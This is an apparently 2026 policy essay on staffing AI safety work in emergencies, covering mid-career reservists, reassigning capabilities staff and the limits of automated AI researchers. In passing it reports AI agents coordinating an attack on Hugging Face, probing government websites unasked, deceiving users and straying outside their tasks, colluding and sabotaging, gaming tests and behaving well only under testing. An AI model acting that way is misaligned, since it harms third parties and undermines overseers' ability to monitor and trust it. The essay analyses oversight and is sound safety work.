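Most fellowships suit people early in their careers. A hospital manager with children is unlikely to give up a salary for three months in Berkeley with no promise of a job afterwards. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* describes one alternative, a 14-week part-time course for people who cannot leave their jobs. A reserve would also let professionals prepare while they keep earning.

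*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that mid-career professionals need much less preparation. It proposes about a week of reading and a weekend workshop, then a grant and introductions to people in the field. The proposal is modelled on Praxis, an event whose organisers invited champion debaters based on their competition results and gave them two days of talks and discussion.

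A critic replied in the comments that such a short introduction might be enough for someone in operations, who could learn the rest at work, but doubted that it would be enough in general. The critic argued that people can pick up a shallow version of another way of thinking on their own, but most need help learning to reason that way. The critic also worried that brilliant debaters might talk everyone into the wrong strategy.

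Both sides may be right, but about different jobs. An accountant who joins a crisis team needs to know what the money is for, and a week of reading is plenty for that. Someone who has to decide which of five suspicious behaviours to investigate first needs to know how earlier investigations went wrong, which is much harder to learn from a workshop. Neither side offers evidence of how workshop graduates perform at work. An organiser could gather some evidence cheaply by giving ten professionals the short introduction, then paying each to spend two weeks on a real task beside an experienced colleague.

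So far, experienced people have found it hard to get into AI safety at all. One senior professional who applied to manage a small team went through eight stages in eight months, with eight hours of work tests. Several people told a public health specialist with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, that former officials were too rigid for AI work. But much of the specialist's job had been responding to new diseases with too little information. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* is by a freelance web designer who began the move in late 2025 and was still trying in June 2026.

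Employers have reason to be cautious, since hundreds of people apply for some posts and candidates with impressive records in operations have sometimes done badly in work trials. But in an emergency, an eight-month hiring process would take longer than every window considered so far except the one-year crunch time. Employers who expect to need experienced outsiders could test a few each year and keep the results, even when they have no job to offer.

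### Which tasks newcomers could do

The table gives estimates of how long a capable newcomer would need before working with little supervision. The last column separates what the evidence supports from what is judgment.

| Task | Likely ramp-up | Access needed | Ease of checking | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing flagged AI behaviour | Days | Records of what the AI did, often confidential | Easy, if two people judge each case | Judgment |
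| Evaluations in a specialist field | 2–4 weeks, beside an experienced evaluator | The model, through a restricted connection | Fairly easy, if a second specialist repeats the scoring | Evidence on learning the tools (ARENA); otherwise judgment |
| Security engineering | Days for standard fixes, months for unfamiliar systems | Internal systems | Fairly easy for known flaws | Evidence on standard fixes (Saint Paul); otherwise judgment |
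| Incident investigation | Days for people who already study AI agents, months for others | Logs, the model and perhaps its training data | Hard, because several causes may fit | Evidence on experienced people (METR); otherwise judgment |
| Interpretability | 3–6 months to a first result | Model weights | Hard | Some evidence (MATS and Anthropic), not broken down by topic |
| Training interventions | 4 months or more | Ability to train the model | Hard, because a gain in one behaviour may harm another | Evidence on research projects (Anthropic); judgment on live products |
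| Operations | Days for finance or law, months for programme management | Ordinary office systems | Fairly easy | Evidence on who needs background knowledge; times are judgment |
| Communication with government | Days for a former official with a technical partner, a year or more for others | Contacts, sometimes a clearance | Hard, because results come late | Evidence that experience matters; times are judgment |

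Reviewing flagged behaviour is probably the best job for large numbers of newcomers. AI companies use automatic monitors to pick out actions that might be harmful, and a person then reads the record and decides whether the alarm was justified. A supervisor can mix in cases with known answers to find out which reviewers are reliable, and send a case to an expert when two reviewers disagree. Each case is a separate piece of work, as VaccinateCA's phone calls were, but the records, unlike those calls, may contain customers' private data, so the company would need confidentiality agreements first.

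The evidence on incident investigation comes from a real case in 2026, when OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total to assess the agents' behaviour independently. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

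The three were new to OpenAI's offices but already knew the subject, so their speed is weak evidence of what a recent graduate could do. Even they would have needed more access to trace the behaviour to its origin. METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

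Interpretability and training interventions are poor choices for newcomers in a 60- or 90-day crisis. People who already do this work could contribute, and newcomers could take over their routine duties to free up their time.

### A biologist's eight weeks

Suppose a biologist who has worked with dangerous viruses joins a team for eight weeks to test whether a new model would help an attacker make a pathogen. The team already has engineers and a set of test questions, and the biologist has passed the necessary checks.

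In the first week, the biologist gets a security briefing and a computer account, then reads the model's answers from earlier tests. In the second and third weeks, the biologist scores answers the team has already marked, without seeing the marks. Some disagreements will arise because the biologist has misunderstood the test, and others because the engineers have misunderstood the biology. For example, the model might have written fluent instructions that would fail at a step only someone with laboratory experience would question.

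From the fourth week to the seventh, the biologist writes harder tasks and an engineer turns them into automatic tests. They also need a baseline, because a high score is less alarming if people with an ordinary search engine do as well on the tasks as people with the model. A second biologist separately scores a sample of the answers. The team spends the last week writing up the results, including which conclusions depend on one person's judgment.

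If the biologist needs three weeks to learn the work and takes up a quarter of a colleague's time while learning, the team breaks even after 3.75 weeks under the break-even formula, and the eight-week stay adds a net 4.25 person-weeks of work. If learning took six weeks and half of a colleague's time, the team would need nine weeks to break even, so it would lose one person-week over the stay. The stay might still be worthwhile, because nobody else on the team could have noticed the faulty step.

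The biologist could do much of the first three weeks' work in advance, during an exercise with an older model. That would help more than a general course in machine learning, since an engineer can write the code. MATS says it opened a biosecurity track in its autumn 2026 fellowship, which ran for ten weeks and ended on 4 December. The track's results should give a better idea of how soon biologists become useful.

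### Mentors and access to models

Many people are already willing to work on AI safety. Completed applications to MATS rose from 878 to 2,210 over three cohorts, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish fellowships in 2026. By some estimates, about that many people in total work on the gravest risks from AI.

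The number of mentors has grown too. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24, and 100 mentors for 120 fellows in the summer of 2026. At the 2023–24 ratio, those 100 mentors could supervise about 315 people. In a crisis, however, many of them would be busy responding to it, because they work at places such as Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute.

How much of an expert's time each newcomer takes up depends on the kind of work. Fellows can manage with an hour of a mentor's time a week because most have their own project and MATS employs research managers to help them. At that rate, 500 newcomers would take up 500 hours a week, or the time of about 12 full-time mentors. Newcomers who joined a team repairing a failing system would need far more help. If each took up half of a colleague's time, as in the earlier example of Brooks's law, 500 of them would take up the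 time of 250 experts.

Research managers could ease the shortage. They track progress, solve practical problems and notice when somebody is stuck. A good manager doesn't have to be a great researcher. Experienced managers from other fields might learn this job faster than they could learn research, though they would still need to know enough to recognise when a question needs an expert.

A shortage of suitable people can still be the limit in some places. Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests that some mentors cannot find applicants they want. Applications predict performance poorly, so fellowships may also be rejecting people who would have done well.

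Access to models is harder to expand than mentoring. OpenAI gives its fellows credits to use its models through the public interface but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows work mainly with open-source models and public interfaces. Limiting access is a sensible precaution, but it means many people finish these programmes without having used the systems they would have to examine in an emergency.

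Computing costs are a smaller obstacle. Anthropic allows about $15,000 a month for each fellow, so 500 people would cost about $7.5 million a month, which a frontier AI company could afford. The company would be much more reluctant to give 500 outsiders access to an unreleased model, since any of them might leak it. It could prepare by letting a few trained people practise on a retired model, through a connection that doesn't give them access to the weights.

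Former fellows are an obvious source of reservists, but three-quarters of MATS's earlier alumni already work in the field, and their employers would probably need them in a crisis. The other quarter would add more to the total workforce. An organiser could ask them now whether they would return for eight weeks, and ask their old mentors which of them could work alone.

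## Moving AI company staff from capabilities to safety work

A frontier AI company could fill many emergency safety jobs by reassigning staff who normally do capabilities work, meaning work that makes its models more powerful. These staff know the code and which colleagues to ask, and the company already trusts them with unreleased models. The chief executive can move them without waiting for security clearances, a new law or another employer's permission.

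Call-up and vetting would therefore take almost no time. The company would still have to teach people the new work, and its leaders would have to be willing to stop the old work. Microsoft did both in 2002, when it halted Windows development for about two months so that 8,500 people could look for security flaws.

### Microsoft's security halt

In late 2001, a Microsoft team of one to two thousand people stopped all other work to improve the security of a new component, the Common Language Runtime, before releasing it. Steve Lipner, the company's director of security assurance, says in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that his colleagues then planned the same thing for Windows.

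| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2001 | Security staff draw up a plan, and senior managers approve it |
| January 2002 | They prepare courses, checklists and a database in which a developer must sign off every Windows file |
| Last week of January | About four trainers teach 8,500 people |
| 1 February | Everyone who works on Windows switches to security |
| End of March | The main review ends, and staff make the repairs during normal development |
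| 24 April 2003 | Microsoft launches Windows Server 2003 |

According to *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), Microsoft's security courses typically lasted half a day. Staff then worked out how an attacker might get into each part of Windows, reviewed the code and attacked it themselves. They gave top priority to the sample code Microsoft supplied to outside programmers, because a flaw there would spread into other companies' products.

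Four people could train 8,500 engineers because the engineers kept their own code and colleagues, and only their task changed. Microsoft therefore avoided most of the delays that Brooks's law describes. An AI company could do the same by giving whole teams a new task instead of spreading their members among the safety staff.

Preparation still took most of January. A company that spent this long preparing in a 60-day emergency would lose about half the time before anyone reviewed anything. Writing the courses and checklists in advance would avoid most of that delay and cost far less than keeping a reserve.

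Bill Gates told customers that the halt took nearly twice the 30 days Microsoft had expected and cost more than $100 million, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. That is about $12,000 for each of the 8,500 people. Other accounts describe a longer halt, of more than two months (Microsoft, 2003) or 10 to 12 weeks (Thurrott, 2002, *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*).

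The best evidence that it worked is the number of serious security bulletins, the notices in which Microsoft announced flaws and their repairs. Microsoft published these figures in 2004:

| Product | Period compared | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on the market | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
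| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

A later interview with Howard on Microsoft's news site gives a smaller improvement for Windows, with 63% fewer serious flaws in the first year. One bulletin can cover several flaws, which may explain the difference. All the figures come from Microsoft, and the halt was only one of several changes. The company also switched off or restricted more than 30 settings in Windows Server 2003 and had a separate security team review it before release. Lipner and Howard thought it was too early for firm conclusions. But three products improved sharply, so the work probably helped.

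The review did not help quickly. Thurrott noted that by mid-September 2002 Microsoft had issued 48 security bulletins that year and was on course to pass the previous year's record of 60. Windows Server 2003 came out almost 13 months after the review ended, and *Viewpoint* (2003), a column published the week after the release, predicted that Microsoft would keep patching for several years. In an AI emergency, a company could install fixes on its own computers much sooner than Microsoft could get customers to replace Windows.

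A harder problem is that Microsoft's engineers were looking for kinds of mistakes that security specialists already understood. An AI company could give its engineers a similar checklist for securing the computers it trains models on, but nobody has one for finding out why a model deceives its users.

### OpenAI's code red

OpenAI has shown that an AI company can redirect its staff within days for a commercial goal. On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released a better model, chief executive Sam Altman declared a "code red". In a memo, he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed work on advertising and AI agents, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). PPC Land reported that he also encouraged temporary transfers between teams and arranged daily calls for the people responsible for improving ChatGPT.

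The company planned to keep this up for eight weeks and end with a product update in late January, according to Fortune (2025). It released GPT-5.2 in mid-December, but must have done most of the work on that model before the memo. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said in an interview that OpenAI had declared code reds before when it wanted staff to concentrate on one goal (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Brad Lightcap, then chief operating officer, called the code red "a way of forcing company focus" (Nusca, *What OpenAI’s ‘code red’ will accomplish*, 2025).

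OpenAI did not say how many people changed teams. Some of the shift seems to have outlasted the emergency. In *"Code Red" memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI*, Gülen (2026) relays a Financial Times report that senior staff had left as the company moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. The report was based on interviews with ten current and former employees. Jerry Tworek, who had led work on reasoning models, was among those who left. According to The American Bazaar, he had repeatedly asked for more resources and clashed with the chief scientist over which research was most promising.

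Tworek might have left anyway. But researchers who see a temporary reassignment become permanent have good reason to resist the next one, so a company that wants to move people to safety work temporarily should tell them when they can go back.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI had a safety reason to redirect staff in the summer of 2026. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and in early August it said it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that the company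 had given no date for resuming it.

Engineers used the time to isolate research systems from the internet, remove shared services that an attacker could exploit, and extend automatic monitoring to more training runs. The monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

It is less clear whether researchers moved to safety work. Heath's (2026) summary in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, a TIME interview with Altman, refers only to "resources". The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control* paraphrases Altman as saying that computing power and researchers had moved to alignment and monitoring. But in the words quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, Altman mentions only computing power: "We've shifted a lot of compute". OpenAI's own statement refers to "substantial engineering work" without saying who did it. Computing power certainly moved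 and engineers spent weeks on security, but it is unknown how many researchers switched to safety or for how long.

The August pause also weakens the argument that insiders always have access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet tools in its research systems, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. Many projects were still waiting on 18 August. A researcher who moved to safety during those weeks might have had no model to test. OpenAI sensibly gave priority to safety and alignment work.

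In late September, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models after disclosing that its agents had searched government websites in ways nobody had asked for. It said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

Reports emerged days later that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the company dropped the release because the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within its authorised task and one of reporting what it had done, according to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety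 Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026).

Cancelling a release does not move anyone to safety work, because the people who built the model can start on the next one.

| Case | What moved | People moved | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2002 | Everyone working on Windows | 8,500 | About two months |
| OpenAI's code red, December 2025 | Priorities and some staff, towards ChatGPT | Not published | Eight weeks planned |
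| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Computing power, engineers' time, perhaps researchers | Not published | Two weeks for the main pause |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | Staff, towards security and monitoring | Not published | At least six weeks |

Anthropic's delay is the clearest recent case of people moving to safety work, because Amodei said directly that the delay freed them to do so. As recently as August, Anthropic had argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

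### Safety teams that OpenAI broke up

Staff have also moved out of dedicated safety teams. In 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that July. About six people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that it never received close to that amount. One said nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%.

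OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said that safety had lost out to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Fortune reported that at least eight more of the company's researchers on the safety of highly advanced AI had left by August. Moving people to safety work achieves little if they cannot run experiments. A training pause helps because it frees computing power at the same time as staff.

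OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in early 2026, after 16 months, and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team had promoted the company's stated aim of benefiting all humanity. The loss to technical safety work was probably small.

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Its head of safety systems left. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes Chen's argument that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product.

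The following month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), neither side disputes that senior people in existing teams now handle the separate risks, so the argument is partly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

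There is a reasonable case for placing safety specialists inside research teams. Working beside the engineers, they can spot a problem while it is still easy to fix, and a separate team's warnings are easier to ignore. The danger is that nobody sees how several moderate risks add up or has the authority to stop a release. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra under the new structure, so safety staff inside research can evidently help stop a release.

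Microsoft's product engineers found and fixed most flaws themselves, and from late 2002 a central security team that did not build the products reviewed each major product before release. The same division of work would suit an AI company in an emergency, because reassigned engineers could fix problems without having to judge whether their own model was safe.

### What companies have promised

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains the boldest promise to redirect staff. It commits OpenAI to "stop competing with and start assisting" another project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter says a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

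The clause would be hard to use at short notice. OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival deserved help, and the two companies would have to negotiate the details when they had the least time. Helping a rival finish its system also would not necessarily make that system safe. There is no public sign that OpenAI has ever invoked the clause.

Current safety policies mostly regulate models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the Critical threshold needs strong enough safeguards even during development. An internal advisory group recommends those safeguards, and the company's leaders accept or reject the advice. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework. No frontier AI company appears to have published a rule that would move a fixed number of people to safety work when a model crosses a threshold.

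The closest example is OpenAI's new alarm system, which pages the safety, security and research teams if automatic monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security limit. The teams are supposed to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is an activation rule with a deadline, but it covers only the first half-hour of an emergency, not the following two months.

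On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had made a voluntary agreement to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Twenty-eight days is too short to recruit many outsiders, so a company without a suitable team would have to build one from its own staff. Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety staff and might comply without moving anyone. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January, a month after the teams.

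A more useful promise would specify the trigger, how many people would move and for how long. For example, a company could commit to moving 200 named engineers to safety work for 60 days whenever a model reached the company's highest risk level, and let the board's safety committee check that they had moved.

### Who would be good at it, and who would want to

Many capabilities staff already do work close to what OpenAI needed in August. The matches below are judgments.

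| Usual work | Closest emergency safety work | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Running training systems | Isolating models from the internet and from each other | Little practice in thinking like an attacker |
| Reinforcement learning research | Finding where a model earns rewards by cheating | May defend training methods they designed |
| Product engineering | Building monitors and alarms | Little experience of models that evade them |
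| Measuring models' performance | Testing for deception and unauthorised actions | Used to models that try to do well on tests |

The first and third groups could probably help within days, since standard security work is quick to learn. The reinforcement learning researchers may be the most valuable, because few outsiders have trained a model of that size. They also have the most to lose from an honest answer, because it might delay a model they have spent a year on.

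Career incentives also favour product work over safety work. In a code red for ChatGPT, staff help a product that may raise the value of their shares, and managers can see the result. An engineer who spends two months looking for deception may find nothing and miss the chance to work on the next major model. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in 2026, which added to the pressure to keep releasing models. A company could reduce the problem by counting emergency safety work fully towards promotion and guaranteeing people their old jobs back, but it could do much less about the incentive that comes from owning shares.

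In an October 2026 essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded people to leave rather than stay and wait for such a call. People who follow this advice could strengthen the outside groups that investigate accidents, and would no longer report to managers with a product to launch. But they would lose access to internal systems, and their knowledge of those systems would soon go out of date.

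Their departure would also make redeployment harder. Microsoft needed only about four people to teach 8,500, but those four already knew how to write secure code. An AI company that had lost its best safety researchers might have thousands of able engineers to reassign and nobody to teach them. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left if the company had not paused in August. If Freedman is right, a company that moves people to safety work when its own test results warrant it will keep more of the specialists it needs to train them. Bengio's advice is strongest for people at companies that would never reassign staff in this way.

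## Human reserves compared with automated AI researchers

An AI company with too few safety specialists could also give the work to automated AI researchers, which are AI systems that carry out research tasks with little human direction. The company would not have to wait for another employer to release them or for clearances, and it could run a thousand copies as soon as it had enough computers. If these systems can do reservists' work, a human reserve is much harder to justify.

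### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages written for human readers. The AI agents' task was to formalise the proof, which means rewriting it in a language such as Lean that lets a computer check every step. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had started a community effort to do this in Lean in 2024, and Anthropic says it was generally expected to take years.

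*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes dozens of agents that finished their work in 11 days under one researcher, Tianyi Peng, who occasionally told them which theorem to work on next. The agents wrote about 6 billion output tokens, the word fragments that a model generates. That would cost about $240,000 at the $40 per million tokens listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The true cost is uncertain because the agents ran on an internal model, and the estimate leaves out the text they read. In the hypothetical reserve described at the start, the same money would buy about 47 useful days from reservists, not counting their pay.

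The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, a problem Brooks would have recognised. Peng's team solved this with a shared map of which statements still needed proof. In November a new team of 1,000 agents, one leading and 999 helping, reproduced the result in 28.7 hours with a third of the output tokens. No researcher steered them, but they started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the September run. MIT's Radiation Laboratory, which also had a head start, took more than a year to grow to 450 people.

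### Faster research at Anthropic

Formalising a proof is an unusual job. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers AI research more generally. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

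The main measurement, based on an index of benchmark scores, put the new pace at 1.9 times the old one. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

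Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up researchers far more than twofold. The argument in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If the whole is advancing twice as fast because of better methods alone, those methods must be improving two to three times as fast.
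2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments, which use computing power. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown four to nine times.
3. Each new idea is harder to find than the last, so keeping up the pace now takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the old amount.

Cotra's estimate is rough, but Anthropic's staff informally report that AI has sped up their research about 12 times. Cotra concludes that probably no amount of hiring could have achieved this. If AI can speed up safety research as much, a few hundred reservists would add little.

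Karthik Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit. A company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments, and allowing for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to under half, according to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026). One of the models Tadepalli uses is:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power for research^0.45

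With no extra computing power, ten times the labour would produce about 3.5 times the progress. A surge of people or agents would therefore increase progress by much less than it increased labour, unless the company also gave them more computers for experiments.

### Agents as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 directly on safety work. The agents tried to train a model out of known faults such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For comparison, 28 human researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, each had up to eight hours to develop one idea. On average, the agents beat the best human ideas after six hours, and starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

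The agents could keep testing and improving their methods, while each person got one attempt, so the result is poor evidence about who has better ideas. It is still good evidence for planning surge staffing, because a crisis team would want to be able to try one fix after another all night. Training interventions were also among the worst jobs for newcomers in the earlier table of safety tasks.

Agents did much worse on open-ended questions. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 in AI credits and more for experiments for each question. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, reviewed the agents' work as conference submissions and rejected both. R&D World reported that David Africa, one of the reviewers, called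 the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers may have preferred their own approach.

| Task | Human baseline | Time or cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalise a known proof | Expected to take years | 11 days, very roughly $240,000 | Complete proof that a computer checked |
| Train known faults out of a model | Best ideas of 28 researchers, up to 8 hours each | 6 hours on average | Agents beat the best human ideas |
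| Answer an open research question and write a paper | The authors' own months of work | 6 days and $3,000, plus computing for experiments | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |

The agents succeeded when a computer could score each attempt and failed when someone had to judge which experiment was worth running. Another test fits this pattern. In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026), agents' ideas matched the human researchers' choice on 24% of the items about the broad problem, but on only 5% of those about the gap in earlier work, the motivation or the method. This is weaker evidence than the rejected papers, because a different choice is not necessarily worse.

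Newer models have not closed the gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave six models real tasks from its own work, including the two models at the top of its capability index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), also from Epoch AI, gives an early answer of "No".

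### What agents cannot settle alone

Lean can reject a false proof no matter how persuasive its author is. A program also confirmed that the agents had proved the theorem itself and not something easier. No comparable program can certify that a model is safe. Researchers can check whether a model deceives users in a set of test conversations, but a model that recognises the test may behave well only during the test. Epoch AI thinks the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to verify.

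The danger is greater if the suspected model, or one closely related to it, does the checking. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that AI-written training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. Using many agents does not guarantee independent opinions, since Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents.

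A government could reduce this risk by having a competitor's model repeat the checks. That would cost far less than a reserve of people, and agencies should arrange access to several companies' models in any case. But companies train the leading models on similar data with similar methods, so the models may share a flaw. Officials would also need people to decide what to do when the models' results differed.

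An emergency can also cut off a company's access to AI agents, as OpenAI's restrictions after the Hugging Face attack did for many projects. The company could fall back on an older model, but its staff would then have to do more of the work themselves. For *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A team that had to return to the older model would need about 1.8 times as many human hours for a task like this.

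Even trusted agents need chips, which the company's customers and capabilities researchers also want. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, losing half the computing power for experiments would reduce research progress by 27% if labour stayed the same. Progress would probably fall further, because the agents supplying that labour run on the same chips. People can read logs and interview staff without the chips, but they need them as much as agents do for experiments.

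Finally, ministers and generals need independent advisers who can explain a recommendation in person and can be fired for misleading them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. An official would want to hear about that disagreement from someone Anthropic did not employ.

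People work slowly, however. A group of METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 78 days. The shorter waiting period that Amodei suggests would have ended before they finished.

### Five reviewers and a thousand agents

Many of these difficulties would ease if reservists directed agents and checked their work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that agents still get their best results when they work with people. When the task was to create a new benchmark, people mattered most in forming the ideas. In the experiment where human ideas did not help, the researchers had already defined the faults and the tests, whereas in a crisis the first job is often to find out what the fault is. The paper also found that current agents were not good enough at locating hacks, where an AI system has cheated to get a good score.

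If people have to check every result, their time limits the output:

checked results per day = the smaller of

- agents × results per agent per day
- reviewers × working hours per day ÷ hours to check one result

Suppose each agent produces one result a day, such as a suspected backdoor or a proposed repair, and each reviewer works eight hours a day. If a result takes two hours to check, one reviewer can keep up with four agents.

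| Agents | Reviewers | Hours to check a result | Checked results per day | Gain from 10 more agents | Gain from one more reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 4 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.1 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 400 | 0 | 80 |

Once there are more than four agents per reviewer, adding another reviewer helps more than adding any number of agents. If checking takes only six minutes, as it might when software does most of the checking, this threshold rises to 80 agents per reviewer. Better checking tools therefore reduce the need for human reviewers when there are few agents, but make each reviewer far more productive when there are thousands.

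Kirgis and colleagues apply the same logic to research as a whole, using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If half of a job has to be done at human speed, doing the other half a hundred times faster makes the whole job slightly less than twice as fast.

A team could get around the limit by checking only some results. With 40 agents and five reviewers, it could check a random half. If one result in 20 had a serious fault, the agents would produce two faulty results a day, and even perfect reviewers would miss one on average. Over 60 days, 60 serious faults would get through, which may be tolerable in a list of suspicious log entries but not in repairs to a power grid. A better option is to let agents compete and send only the most promising results to reviewers. Adding agents could then still help, because reviewers would see better candidates, provided the agents ranked them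 honestly.

New reviewers also have to learn the work. After accounting for mentoring time, the cleared reservist in the earlier example adds 32 useful days in a 60-day window, or 128 extra checked results at four a day. But each reservist takes up half of a mentor's time for two weeks, so five staff reviewers could train only ten at once and would check nothing themselves during that time. AI tools that speed newcomers' learning would help, but training the reservists before the crisis would help more.

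The agency or company should choose reservists for different skills from those of an ordinary research team. Someone who writes code quickly adds little when a thousand AI agents can write it faster. Evaluators who can tell when a good score is meaningless, or biologists who notice that a recipe would fail in a laboratory, could be the scarcest staff.

### Two forecasts and the life of a reserve

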